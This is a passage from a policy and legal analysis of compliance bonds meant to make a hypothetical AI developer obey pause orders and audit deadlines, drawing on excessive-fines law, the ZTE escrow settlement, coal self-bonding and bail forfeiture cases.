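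The Court judged the gravity of the offense by the harm and the other penalties available. Bajakajian's $357,144 was 71 times the $5,000 maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines. D's $1.54 billion pause bond is only 3.4 times the bill's maximum civil penalty for 45 days of defiance, and the offense is much graver than failing to declare cash. The audit bond is more vulnerable to challenge. If its report were one day late, D would lose $104 million for a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, and its lawyers would compare the delay to Bajakajian's failure to file a form. Spreading the forfeiture over 90 days, at about $1.2 million a day, would largely remove this problem, and D would still lose the whole sum if it never delivered a report.

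A case pending before the U.S. Supreme Court may change how courts make this comparison. Alaska convicted Kenneth Jouppi, a bush pilot, after a passenger brought a six-pack of beer on a flight to a village that bans alcohol. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of his $95,000 airplane. According to Riker Danzig's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive Fine*, the Alaska court stressed the general harm that illegal alcohol does in rural Alaska and accepted a forfeiture worth nine and a half times the maximum fine.

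The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to review the decision. The question is whether courts may consider the gravity of an offense "purely in the abstract" or should look at what the particular defendant did (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS adds excessive fine case to its 2026-27 docket*, 2026). The abstract approach would favor an AI agency, which could point to the catastrophe that pauses are meant to prevent. Under the other approach, D could argue that its own forbidden training run was small and hurt nobody. Whichever approach the Court chooses, it would help if Congress set the amounts itself and explained why breaking a pause is so serious, because the Court said in Bajakajian's case that judges should defer substantially to legislatures on the proper punishment.

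If D voluntarily posts a bond under a contract with the government, the sum must also satisfy the rule against penalties, under which American courts refuse to enforce unreasonably large liquidated damages. English courts once enforced "penal bonds", which made the full sum due after any breach, whatever the damage. Judges increasingly softened the results, and according to Dickens and colleagues, legislatures in England and the United States eventually prohibited them.

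This rule conflicts with the formula, which divides by q to account for undetected violations and so makes the bond larger than the gain. A court will consider only the loss from the violation before it. Dickens and colleagues cite this limit as one reason employers pay for monitoring instead of demanding large bonds. The Eleventh Circuit was more permissive when it enforced Akrum Alrahib's $2.5 million bail bond as liquidated damages, but that bond secured a defendant's release under federal bail law.

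The parties to a voluntary bond should therefore estimate the harm before they sign and record the estimate in the contract. Suppose they agree that defying a justified suspension order carries a 10% chance of a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, which would support a bond of $1.54 billion. D could object that most of this harm would fall on the public rather than on the government, which is the party to the contract. It would be even harder to justify valuing the harm from a late audit at $104 million. Congress could remove the doubt about these amounts by authorizing voluntary bonds and setting their maximum size, although the ban on excessive fines might then apply to them too.

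## Choosing who posts the security and in what form

The $1.54 billion pause bond deters Developer D only if the agency can collect it. Cash in an independent bank is the easiest security to collect, but it is expensive for D to provide. D's own promise to pay costs D almost nothing, but it may be worthless by the time the agency needs it. The three largest American coal companies, for example, had promised to cover $2.3 billion of their own mine cleanup costs, and all three filed for bankruptcy within eight months.

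### Six forms of security

D could put cash in escrow, where a neutral bank holds it under written instructions about who gets it and when. D could also buy a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the agency as soon as the agency presents certain documents, or a surety bond, which is a similar promise, usually from an insurance company. If D has a parent company, the parent could guarantee the sum. D could also give only its own promise to pay, or pledge assets such as its shares or computing capacity.

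The comparison below is for the pause bond and assumes, as before, that tying up cash costs D four percentage points a year. The fees of 1% for a letter of credit and 2% for a surety bond are illustrative.

| Form | Who bears the loss | Yearly cost to D | Speed of payment | If D goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | D | $62 million | Days | Money is there, but a trustee may contest it |
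| Letter of credit | D; the bank if D can't repay it | $15 million | Days | Bank still pays |
| Surety bond | D; the surety if D can't repay it | $31 million | Weeks, or years if the surety goes to court | Surety still pays, if it is solvent |
| Parent guarantee | Parent | Little | Months or years if the parent objects | Depends on the parent's own finances |
| D's own promise | D | Almost nothing | Months or years if D objects | Agency may get little or nothing |
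| Pledged shares or chips | D's shareholders or D | Legal costs and less room to borrow | Months | Court can block a sale |

A bank or surety that pays the agency will normally demand the money back from D, so D keeps its incentive to comply. An insurance policy that covered the forfeiture would remove that incentive, so the bond should forbid D from insuring against its own default.

Letters of credit pay faster than most surety bonds because the bank looks only at documents. If the agency presents a signed declaration of default, the bank pays without asking whether the developer actually restarted its paused training run. A surety can usually raise any defense that the developer could raise. Some sureties agree to pay on demand, which makes their bonds almost as good for the agency as a letter of credit.

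A forfeiture is harder to collect in bankruptcy than an ordinary debt. A filing automatically stops most attempts to collect from the debtor. If the firm is then liquidated, the federal Bankruptcy Code ranks penalties and forfeitures behind ordinary unsecured debts, except where they compensate the government for an actual financial loss. The trustee may also cancel a lien that secures such a penalty, so the government could lose its claim on pledged chips, and perhaps on cash that still legally belongs to D. The escrow agreement should leave D with only a right to get the money back if it complies. A letter of credit mostly avoids the problem because the bank pays with its own money.

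Pledged shares have the advantage that their value should rise if D gains by defaulting, but the effect is small. Suppose D is worth $200 billion and pledges $1.54 billion of its shares. If a forbidden training run makes D worth $250 billion, the forfeiture grows by only $385 million. If D is failing, the shares may be worth nothing. Holding the shares also gives the agency a conflict of interest, because it profits when D's business does well.

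If D pledged computing capacity as security, the agency could stop the training by seizing the chips, which would be more useful than collecting money. But D may rent its chips or have already pledged them to lenders, and their resale value falls as better chips come out. Seizure therefore works better as a separate power than as a way to raise $1.54 billion.

### ZTE's escrow account

The closest precedent for a large cash compliance bond involves ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE reported 2025 revenue of 133.9 billion yuan (roughly $19 billion), which makes it about the size of D.

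In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export American goods illegally to Iran, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. It also settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bureau suspended $300 million of the $661 million penalty for seven years, and would waive that part if ZTE complied with the settlement. It also suspended a ban on ZTE's use of American technology.

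A year later ZTE admitted that it had twice lied to the bureau about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It had instead rewarded employees with bonuses. In April 2018 the bureau activated the ban, which cut off ZTE's supply of chips and software and forced it to halt major operations, according to Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025). President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, then expressed support for the company.

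The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) replaced the earlier deal that June. It required ZTE to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow for ten years at an American bank that ZTE chose and the bureau approved. ZTE also had to complete audits on time and obey export law, among other conditions. If ZTE breaks any condition, the bureau can claim some or all of the escrowed money, and the escrow agent must pay as soon as it receives a copy of the order. Commerce lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE made the deposit.

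The monitoring terms are stricter than those for any embedded assessor now working at an AI developer. The bureau selects a special compliance coordinator, and ZTE pays for the coordinator and an expected staff of at least six. The coordinator has access to all relevant employees, records and facilities, subject to legal privilege, and reports to the bureau as well as to ZTE's chief executive and board. ZTE can't hire the coordinator for five years after the order ends. ZTE must also deliver nine audit reports. The last six each cover a year and are due two months after it ends, and for each of these ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

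The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) called the suspended ban, the escrow and the compliance team "three interlocking elements". The ban is the most powerful, since it had already brought ZTE close to a standstill, but it was so damaging that the government lifted it within three months. The escrow gives officials a lesser penalty that they can impose in part, without closing the company.

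ZTE also remained on criminal probation under a separate monitor. In October 2018 the court extended the probation from three years to five because of ZTE's lies and, by its own account, imposed the suspended $300 million fine. In 2021 a grand jury indicted the former director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. The indictment alleged that Chinese scientists had come to the United States on visas for research at Georgia Tech but worked for ZTE.

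ZTE argued that a parent company was not responsible for its subsidiary. Judge Ed Kinkeade rejected this in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022), noting that ZTE's parent had approved and funded the payments and that its plea agreement covered subsidiaries. He found the allegation true but did not revoke ZTE's probation. ZTE had improved its compliance, and it was unclear whether he could impose any new sentence on a company that had already received the maximum fine and five years' probation. He observed that such a company had "little to no incentive to comply". The probation ended that month, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*.

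According to ZTE's annual report for 2025, the $400 million was still in escrow, and the bureau will waive it after the ten years end in June 2028 if ZTE complies. The waiver may be in doubt. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Justice Department was pursuing a foreign bribery case that could cost ZTE more than $1 billion, and that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether the same facts breached the 2018 agreement.

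Escrow therefore solves the problem of collection, but it doesn't make forfeiture certain. The 2018 agreement required ZTE to honor its plea agreement, which barred it and its subsidiaries from committing felonies. Judge Kinkeade's finding appears to have given the bureau grounds to take at least part of the money, but four years later it had taken none. A compliance bond should require the agency to declare a forfeiture after a default, as the federal bail rule requires of a judge.

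No one can say how much the $400 million deterred ZTE, because the company faced the ban and the monitors at the same time. Kinkeade thought ZTE would have made little progress without the court's monitor.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, for example by regrading and replanting it. They must provide a financial guarantee so that the government can do the work if they don't. A company normally buys a surety bond or puts up collateral such as cash, a letter of credit or real estate. But the act lets states accept a self-bond from a company that meets certain conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a self-bond as a guarantee based on the company's own finances.

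Self-bonding saves a healthy company a lot of money, but it seems safe only while the company stays healthy. After coal demand fell, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report by the advocacy group WORC. Together they held $2.3 billion in self-bonds, out of a national total that Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put at $3.86 billion.

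Regulators acted only after coal companies were already short of money. In May 2016 the head of the federal mining office recommended that states accept no new self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016). The office tightened its guidance in August and told states to check immediately whether companies still qualified. In July, $3.6 billion of self-bonds had still been outstanding, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) reported. Demanding collateral from the companies by then would have been difficult, and a bankruptcy court might have undone any transfer made within 90 days before filing.

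The $2.3 billion was at risk, but not necessarily lost. WORC warned that a self-bond becomes an uncollectible IOU if the company liquidates before finishing the cleanup, but a company that reorganizes can keep mining and restoring land. Peabody negotiated a cleanup deal with three states, and Alpha reached one with the federal government. But without security they could cash, officials had to bargain with bankrupt companies.

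GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reported that some people in the field thought self-bonds had become riskier. Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reported that GAO recommended ending self-bonding and that regulators held about $10.2 billion in financial guarantees of all kinds for coal cleanup. Surety bonds carry some of the same risk, since a few insurers may guarantee many mines. IEEFA's *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs runs deep* called for closer scrutiny of these insurers' obligations too.

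An unsecured promise from D would be weakest if the AI market collapsed, because D might then be desperate enough to break a pause and unable to pay the penalty. Several developers could be in trouble at once, and parent guarantees and pledged shares would lose value too. The agency should therefore refuse self-bonds from the outset, however rich the developer is, rather than wait for its credit rating to fall.

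### Collecting from bail sureties

A solvent guarantor can also fail to pay. In California, some bail sureties have avoided payment because a court made procedural mistakes. Those cases can't be used to estimate how much money courts lose overall, because uncontested payments rarely produce a published opinion. If the agency collected only 70% of the forfeitures it declared, the chance that D would lose its money would fall from 60% to 42%, and the necessary bond would rise from $1.54 billion to $2.2 billion.

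California bars a surety with an overdue judgment from posting new bonds. This rule is worth copying because it puts the surety's whole business at risk over one unpaid debt. It would work less well if only two or three companies were willing to guarantee AI developers, because suspending one of them might leave several developers without a bond.

### Would a surety watch the developer?

A bail agent has good reason to remind clients of court dates and pursue those who miss them, because many clients could never repay a $100,000 bond. D could probably repay $1.54 billion, so its surety would lose money only if D were insolvent. The surety would therefore study D's accounts and have much less interest in what D was training.

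One remedy would be to make the surety bear part of the loss. If D had to repay the surety only 90% of a forfeiture, the bond would have to rise to $1.71 billion to deter D as strongly as before, and the surety would have $171 million of its own money at risk. It would then want reports from the resident assessor, warnings of late audits, and a right to raise its fee or demand collateral if D refused access. This arrangement is close to insurance, and people disagree about whether insurers do this kind of monitoring well.

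Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out the conditions under which insurers reduce harm. Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Insurers help overall only if their inspections, prices and safety rules do more good than that carelessness does damage. In Trout's analysis this is most likely when:

- the customers are a few large companies, so inspecting each one is affordable;
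- the insurer could suffer a catastrophic loss and can't just wait for claims data to accumulate;
- liability is strict and clear, which leaves less room for lawyers to reduce payouts without reducing harm;
- the insurer specializes in the industry, and ideally its customers own it;
- the market is concentrated, so rivals can't take advantage of an insurer's safety research without paying for it.

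Nuclear power insurance is the model. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on what its inspectors find. Trout proposes requiring the few leading AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

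The proposal would also exclude "pure captives", insurance subsidiaries that cover only their own parent. A compliance bond needs the same exclusion, because otherwise D could set up a captive to guarantee the $1.54 billion, which would amount to a self-bond.

D would meet several of these conditions, since it is a large customer with a large bond. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. The surety's $171 million share would exceed that amount. The trigger is also clear. But Trout is writing about accidents, and a developer chooses whether to break a pause. Insurers generally want losses to be unintentional, because they can't set an adequate premium for a customer who decides when a loss occurs.

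### Making rivals share the loss

AI developers might watch one another more effectively than an insurer could. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as compute and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, which make insurers pay when another insurer fails.

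Each developer could end up paying for its rivals' mistakes, so it would have a reason to press them to be careful. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The law could include an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about such cooperation. A developer might take more risks if others would pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the developer had run out of money, although he would allow exceptions when a developer's failure might make AI less safe.

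The idea could be adapted to a compliance bond. Suppose developer D owes $1.54 billion after breaking a pause but can pay only $500 million. Three rivals with 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining industry's compute would split the $1.04 billion shortfall, owing $520 million, $312 million and $208 million respectively.

This would probably work worse for a pause than for a catastrophe. Nobody can hide a catastrophe, but rivals that learned of a secret training run might keep quiet to avoid a $1.04 billion bill. The rule could excuse any developer that reported the breach promptly. But even honest rivals can't see into D's data centers, and giving them access would expose D's trade secrets. Rivals would also owe nothing as long as D could pay its whole bond, so they would have little financial reason to watch.

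### Why a monitoring surety may not appear

Few companies may be able or willing to act as surety. Trout reports that insurers might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Those prices are for liability insurance. If a surety charged the same rate for D's $1.54 billion bond, the fee would be $92 million to $154 million a year, and D would be better off depositing cash, which would cost it $62 million.

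A surety could charge less if it expected D to comply, but it would have no record of past defaults to base that on. Trout concludes from other catastrophic risks that insurers price "known unknowns" fairly well but do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. For example, insurers did not foresee the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and abruptly reduced terrorism cover afterward.

Several developers could also forfeit their bonds at the same time. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a widely used training method might order every leading developer to pause in the same week. The developers would have similar reasons to disobey, and if they all did, a company that had guaranteed four of them would face four claims at once. A mutual would be especially exposed because the defaulting developers would also be its owners.

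Even a surety with a lot of money at stake may find cheaper ways to protect it than monitoring. Trout cites cyber insurers that hire lawyers who help clients conceal damaging information. D's surety could similarly focus on finding mistakes in the agency's notices, or lobby for longer grace periods and easier release from the bond. A stricter pause rule would create more claims, so the surety would have less reason to support it than insurers had to lobby for mandatory airbags, which reduced claims.

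Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and may therefore favor insurance, although the company did not fund the research. Trout accepts in the paper that a suitable insurer won't emerge without government intervention, so an AI bond program that began now would have to operate without one.

### A form for Developer D

For D's pause bond, a mix of escrow and letters of credit would be better than either alone. D could put $514 million in escrow, enough to cover what it would forfeit on the first day of forbidden training. Four banks could each provide a letter of credit for about $257 million to cover the rest. At the assumed rates, this would cost D about $31 million a year, half as much as an all-cash bond. The $104 million audit bond is small enough for a single letter of credit, which would cost about $1 million a year.

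Each letter should require payment within five business days of a signed declaration of default. It should also let the agency draw the full amount if the bank gives notice that it won't renew and D finds no replacement within 30 days. The money would stay in a separate account until any dispute over the default ended. The agency would choose a monitor at D's expense, as in ZTE's settlement, because the banks would have no reason to visit D's data centers. If a specialized mutual later became available, it could guarantee part of the bond, provided it bore some of the loss.

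A smaller developer may not be able to get a letter of credit without depositing cash with the bank, in which case it might as well put that cash in escrow. If the developer can afford neither, the agency could accept a smaller bond and monitor the developer more closely, but it should not accept the developer's own promise in place of the missing money.

The first sign of trouble will probably be a request to weaken the security. D might ask to replace a bank with its own parent company or a captive insurer, or to have its cash released because its credit rating is excellent. A bank might also decline to renew, or the agency might discover that the same four banks guarantee every large developer and have lent heavily to those developers' data centers. The agency should make a small test draw on each letter of credit every year, repay it immediately, and treat a payment that takes three weeks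 as a serious warning. The clearest sign of failure would be the agency not collecting the security, for any reason, after a documented default.

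## Declaring a default and deciding whether it is excused

When Developer D misses an audit or breaks a pause, someone has to decide whether D loses all of the bond, part of it or none. For bail, federal judges weigh a list of factors and may return as much or as little as they think just. Some states instead list the acceptable excuses in a statute, or tie the refund to how long the defendant was missing. A compliance bond should follow those states, with a short list of excuses and a fixed scale of reductions, because open discretion would give D good reason to spend years arguing over $1.54 billion.

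### The federal factors

Federal Rule 46(f) lets a judge forgive a forfeiture that justice does not require, but it doesn't define what justice requires. Appeals courts have therefore developed lists of factors. The Ninth Circuit weighed six in *United States v. Nguyen* (2002). The Fifth Circuit set out four in *United States v. Parr* (1979) and applied them in *United States v. Cervantes* (1982). In *United States v. Clanton* (2026), the Second Circuit relied on six from *United States v. Gambino* (1994).

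| Factor | Nguyen | Parr | Gambino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willfulness of the breach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost and inconvenience to the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the delay | | Yes | |
| Explanation or mitigating factors | Yes | | Yes |
| Surety's help in catching the defendant | Yes | | Yes |
| Whether the surety is a professional, or a relative or friend | Yes | | Yes |
| Whether the bond was a suitable size | Yes | | |
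| Deterrence, or the public interest in attendance | | Yes | Yes |

Courts usually give the most weight to whether the default was willful. Oscar Cervantes, convicted of conspiracy to defraud the United States, failed to report to prison on 29 January 1981 and turned himself in a few days later. A marshal had located him on the first day, so his default cost the government very little. Cervantes blamed a skin infection. His doctor testified that the jail could have treated it, that he hadn't known Cervantes was due there, and that Cervantes himself had suggested a hospital 280 miles from the court. Cervantes also claimed that a lawyer had promised to handle everything, which the lawyer denied. The trial judge still kept the whole $20,000 bond, and the Fifth Circuit agreed.

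The court refused to limit the forfeiture to the government's expenses, because many defendants would then happily pay for their own recapture in exchange for some freedom. D would have the same incentive if its forfeiture were limited to the agency's expenses. Discovering a forbidden training run might take an assessor only a few hours, while the run could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to D.

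A jury had acquitted Cervantes of bail jumping on the same evidence that persuaded the judge he had defaulted willfully. The two results are compatible because prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, while a person who wants bond money back must justify its return. D should not recover its bond merely because prosecutors decide not to charge anyone.

Parr missed a late-afternoon hearing on whether to revoke his bond and killed himself early the next morning. The trial judge returned only $35,000 of the $75,000 that another man had deposited for him. After two appeals, the Fifth Circuit limited the forfeiture to $10,000, still five times what the default had cost the government. The appeals court thought the trial judge should not have counted the lost chance to punish Parr, because bail is not meant to punish.

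Vinh Nguyen, convicted of loan fraud, had to report to prison by noon on 22 March 1999. He went to an emergency room complaining of nosebleeds and left at 12:05. The hospital found nothing that needed treatment and refused to write him an excuse. He then got a note from his own doctor's office by claiming he needed it for work, gained another week, and missed the new deadline too. Marshals later arrested him at a workplace. The Ninth Circuit let the government keep the full $100,000 bond, which his sister-in-law and brother-in-law had secured with their houses. The sister-in-law was also his lawyer, and the court counted it against her that she had repeatedly filed motions to delay his surrender.

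Judge Kleinfeld dissented. Nguyen had stayed in the area, and Kleinfeld thought the government had done little more than make phone calls and drive around town. The trial judge had explained why there should be a forfeiture but not why it should be $100,000 rather than, say, $5,000.

The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in two short decisions on 28 May 2025. In *United States v. Buntenbah* (2025), Michael Buntenbah lost his $250,000 bond. The judges accepted that some factors may have favored him, but approved the trial court's focus on the willfulness and "egregiousness" of his conduct. In *United States v. Ontiveros* (2025), Rosa Luz Cebreros de Rojo lost the $100,000 she had posted for her son. She argued that nothing showed she had known of his plan to flee. The trial court considered this argument, gave her son 15 more days to surrender, and then kept the money.

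In the Second Circuit case, relatives and friends of Tony Clanton owed $1 million after he left New York City and stopped reporting to pretrial officers. They pointed out that he had not missed a court date and that they had given the FBI information. The trial judge thought the information was of little use because Clanton was still at large. The appeals court accepted that "reasonable minds could differ" about how to weigh these facts, but upheld the judgment. Police have since caught Clanton, so the sureties can ask for some of the money back.

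Appeals courts overturn these decisions only for an abuse of discretion, so the result depends heavily on the trial judge. Stephen Ivers hid under a false name for four hours, and his father recovered 99% of the bond after an appeal, while Cervantes was missing for a few days and recovered nothing. A lawyer who knew all the factors could not have predicted both results with much confidence.

### Fixed excuses and sliding scales

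Texas allows judges much less freedom. Its article 22.13, as published by FindLaw, lists five causes "and no other" that release a defendant and surety: an invalid bond, charges filed too late, the defendant's death before the forfeiture, jail elsewhere in the United States within a set period, and sickness or an "uncontrollable circumstance". A defendant who pleads sickness must show that the absence was not his fault and must normally still appear before final judgment.

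The Florida Statutes' *Forfeiture of the bond; when and how directed* (2025) requires a judge to cancel a forfeiture if circumstances beyond the defendant's control made attendance impossible, or if the defendant was dead, deported, detained or in a hospital. The statute expressly rules out the economic consequences of attending as an excuse, which matters a great deal for a company that would lose sales by obeying a pause. Florida courts take the list of excuses literally. According to Insurance Business' *Florida court overturns bond discharge in Palmetto Surety case*, an appeals court reversed a trial judge who had released a surety for a reason not on the list. The surety had also filed after the 60-day deadline.

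Both Florida and New Jersey reward a defendant's late return, even when there was no excuse for the absence. New Jersey judges used to be able to forgive a forfeiture "in the interest of justice". Grant (2017), in *Bail and Bail Forfeitures*, a directive to the state's courts, announced the removal of those words from the court rules and issued a scale based mainly on the number of days the defendant was missing. It is a starting point that a judge can adjust for the facts. The directive has two aims: giving sureties a reason to find fugitives, and keeping them willing to post bail at all. Florida sets its own maximum refunds in the Florida Statutes' *Remission of forfeiture; conditions* (2025). On a $100,000 bond, the two scales compare as follows:

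| Defendant back after | Lost in New Jersey | Minimum lost in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $1,000 to $10,000 | Nothing |
| 45 days | $11,000 to $20,000 | Nothing |
| 75 days | $21,000 to $40,000 | Nothing |
| 120 days | $41,000 to $60,000 | $5,000 |
| 200 days | $61,000 to $80,000 | $10,000 |
| 300 days | $81,000 to $99,000 | $15,000 |
| 400 days | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The surety may also have to pay the cost of bringing the defendant back. Florida refuses a refund if the delay has thwarted the prosecution, and New Jersey refuses one while the defendant is still missing. A percentage alone also doesn't show how much money is at stake. The New Jersey Appellate Division, ruling under the state's older guidelines, noted that losing half of a $100,000 bond is very different from losing half of a $5,000 one. For D's pause bond, one percentage point is worth $15.4 million.

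### Forgiving small violations

A different test applies to immigration bonds, which people post to leave immigration detention or to guarantee that a visitor will go home. Under the current regulation, restated in the Department of Homeland Security's *Immigration Bonds; Technical Amendment* (2026), only a "substantial violation" of a bond's conditions breaches it. An earlier version allowed forfeiture for any violation. In *International Fidelity Insurance v. Crosland* (1980), a federal court held that the government could not ignore the change by calling every violation substantial. The court suggested considering how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional, and whether the person acted in good faith and tried to put it right. In *Gomez-Granados v. Smith* (1985), the District of Utah used the same factors in a dispute over $3,000.

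In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Kubacki* (1981), a Polish visitor overstayed by three weeks because he and his uncle believed he had permission for two months. The American vice consul confirmed that the visa was for a two-month visit. A regional commissioner canceled the bond, so the uncle got his money back.

A much shorter delay cost another family $7,500 in the Regional Commissioner's *Matter of Arbelaez-Istaranjo* (1983). The man appeared 24 hours late for a hearing, supposedly because of flu. His lawyer called an hour after the hearing should have started, gave no explanation, and promised that the man would come that afternoon, but he didn't. The lawyer produced a doctor's note only after the government had declared a breach, and the note was an undated, preprinted form that mentioned no illness or treatment.

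The test is humane, but under it the immigration agency has to judge the person's intentions before it can declare a default and claim the money. Applied to D, the test would require an investigation into what D's executives knew while forbidden training continued. The federal bail sequence avoids this by declaring the default first and considering such factors only when D asks for relief.

### Discretion or a list

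Discretion handles unforeseen events, such as Parr's suicide, better than fixed rules do. It also lets a judge reject a clever excuse that technically fits the rules. But D's lawyers can argue over every factor, and a judge who finds the sum shocking can return most of it without saying exactly why.

A list gives D and its bank a much clearer idea of what a default will cost. But it doesn't prevent fabricated excuses, since sickness is on Texas's list and both Nguyen and Cervantes claimed to be sick. Evidence from the time of the default exposed both claims, especially evidence from doctors who had not been told that their patients were due in prison. The rules about proof may therefore matter more than the choice between a list and discretion.

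A list can also be unfair. Kubacki's honest mistake would not fit easily under either state's list. A general clause for events beyond D's control would cover most accidents, and a scale of reductions could deal with innocent errors the clause leaves out.

Copying a bail scale would be a serious mistake for a pause. Bail scales reward defendants for returning because a court can usually still try someone who comes back after a month, but if D stops training after a month, it has already got what it wanted. Suppose D defies an order for all 45 days, and a judge applies New Jersey's scale and returns 80% of the bond. On the earlier assumptions, the bond would have to be about $6.2 billion, rather than $1.54 billion, to deter D.

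An excuse clause for both bonds might read:

> The court will set aside a forfeiture only if Developer D proves that an event outside its control made it impossible to comply, that D had taken reasonable precautions, that D told the agency within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and that D complied as soon as it could. Cost, lost sales and a competitor's conduct are not excuses. A contractor's failure is not an excuse if D caused it or could have prevented it.

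### What a company knows

Bail courts ask whether one person knew he was supposed to be in court. D might have thousands of employees, some of whom know about a suspension order and others of whom know that a training run has restarted. The bail cases provide no rule for combining what different people know, so the bond needs to include one.

D should be treated as knowing what is known to anyone with authority to start, stop or supervise the restricted work, and to its legal, security and compliance staff. Their knowledge should be added together, so that D does not escape if the legal department knows of the order and a training manager knows of the run, but neither tells the other. If the rule counted only the chief executive's knowledge, D could protect its bond by keeping the chief executive uninformed. Counting every employee's knowledge would go too far, because one rebellious engineer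 could then make an otherwise careful company a deliberate violator.

The rule should cover affiliates and contractors, or D could move the work to a subsidiary and deny responsibility for it, as ZTE tried to do.

Reckless ignorance means ignoring an obvious risk that a violation is happening. D would be reckless if a manager dismissed an alert that the suspended model was training, or if D switched off the alerts before the order arrived. A bond should treat reckless ignorance more harshly than an accident, because otherwise D would save money by not looking. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Nguyen's sureties, who had a duty to find out whether he was complying and were not owed notice from the court.

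### Innocent guarantors

A guarantor can lose money without having done anything wrong, as Cebreros did. A mother who may lose her savings because her son ran away has a strong case for mercy. A bank that sells D a letter of credit has a much weaker case, since it charges for taking the risk.

The bank's innocence should therefore be irrelevant. If ignorance were a defense, D would look for the bank that asked the fewest questions, and the agency might win against D but still collect nothing. A bank also should not be able to argue that the agency ought to have rejected it as too financially weak. Clanton's sureties made this argument, and the Second Circuit answered that the procedures for checking a surety's finances protect the government, not the surety.

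A guarantor that helps the agency deserves some credit. Suppose a specialized surety has agreed to bear 10% of any forfeiture, and its inspector discovers a secret training run and tells the agency. The agency could excuse the surety's 10% and collect that share from D instead. D would still lose the full amount, and the surety would have a reason to report the violation.

### Credit for reporting and repair

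D will report its own violations only if reporting costs less than keeping quiet. The first day of forbidden training puts $514 million of D's bond at risk. If D has a 60% chance of losing it by staying silent, silence costs D $308 million on average. D therefore has to keep more than 40% of the $514 million by reporting, or it would do better to hide the violation. The following scale, whose percentages are illustrative, does this:

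| Type of default | Forfeited if D reports within 24 hours and repairs | Forfeited if the agency discovers it first |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, or an unauthorized act that managers had no warning of | 25% | 75% |
| Reckless | 50% | 100% |
| Deliberate | 100% | 100% |

The percentages apply only to the tranches that D's violation has put at risk. An accident that D never notices would cost it 45% of those tranches on average (60% of 75%), so D would also have a reason to look for accidents. If D notices an accident and hides it, the default becomes deliberate.

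Repair has to remove as much of the gain as possible. D would have to stop the run, delete the new version of the model and any copies, and give the assessor the logs. D should not get the whole tranche back, because its researchers might still have learned something from the run and because D might try to pass off a deliberate run as an accident. If D reports a second accident within a year, it should count as reckless.

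D would get nothing back after a deliberate default. The pause bond could be smaller because it would not have to allow for a refund, but the worked examples below keep it at $1.54 billion.

### Four defaults by Developer D

D hired an auditor in January, opened its records in March and answered every request on time. On 23 June, the auditor resigns after discovering that one of its partners owns shares in D. D tells the agency the next day and asks for more time.

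D should get an extension and forfeit nothing, because it met its own obligations and could not have delivered a complete report from a new auditor in a week. Under Texas law, D would still have to perform, and the agency should require the same. The agency might set a new date of 29 August, require the old auditor to hand over its working papers, and begin forfeiture the next day if no report has arrived. It should also question the old auditor privately, because "conflict of interest" could be a polite way to conceal a dispute over missing records.

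If the auditor left because D had withheld records or stopped paying, however, D should lose about $1.2 million for each day after 30 June, up to the full $104 million. The same should apply if D hired the auditor only in May and so had no time to recover when something went wrong. In either case, a report that arrived 20 days late would cost D about $23 million.

**D refuses access, citing a security emergency.** On day 10 of a suspension order, D locks the resident assessor out of its main computing cluster for five days. It says intruders have stolen employees' passwords.

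A real intrusion might justify a short lockout. The agency should ask whether D also shut out its own engineers, reported the intrusion at once, and made its security records at the time. It should also ask any outside security consultant whether D had mentioned the order. A consultant who recommended a lockout without knowing about the assessor is in the same position as Nguyen's and Cervantes's doctors.

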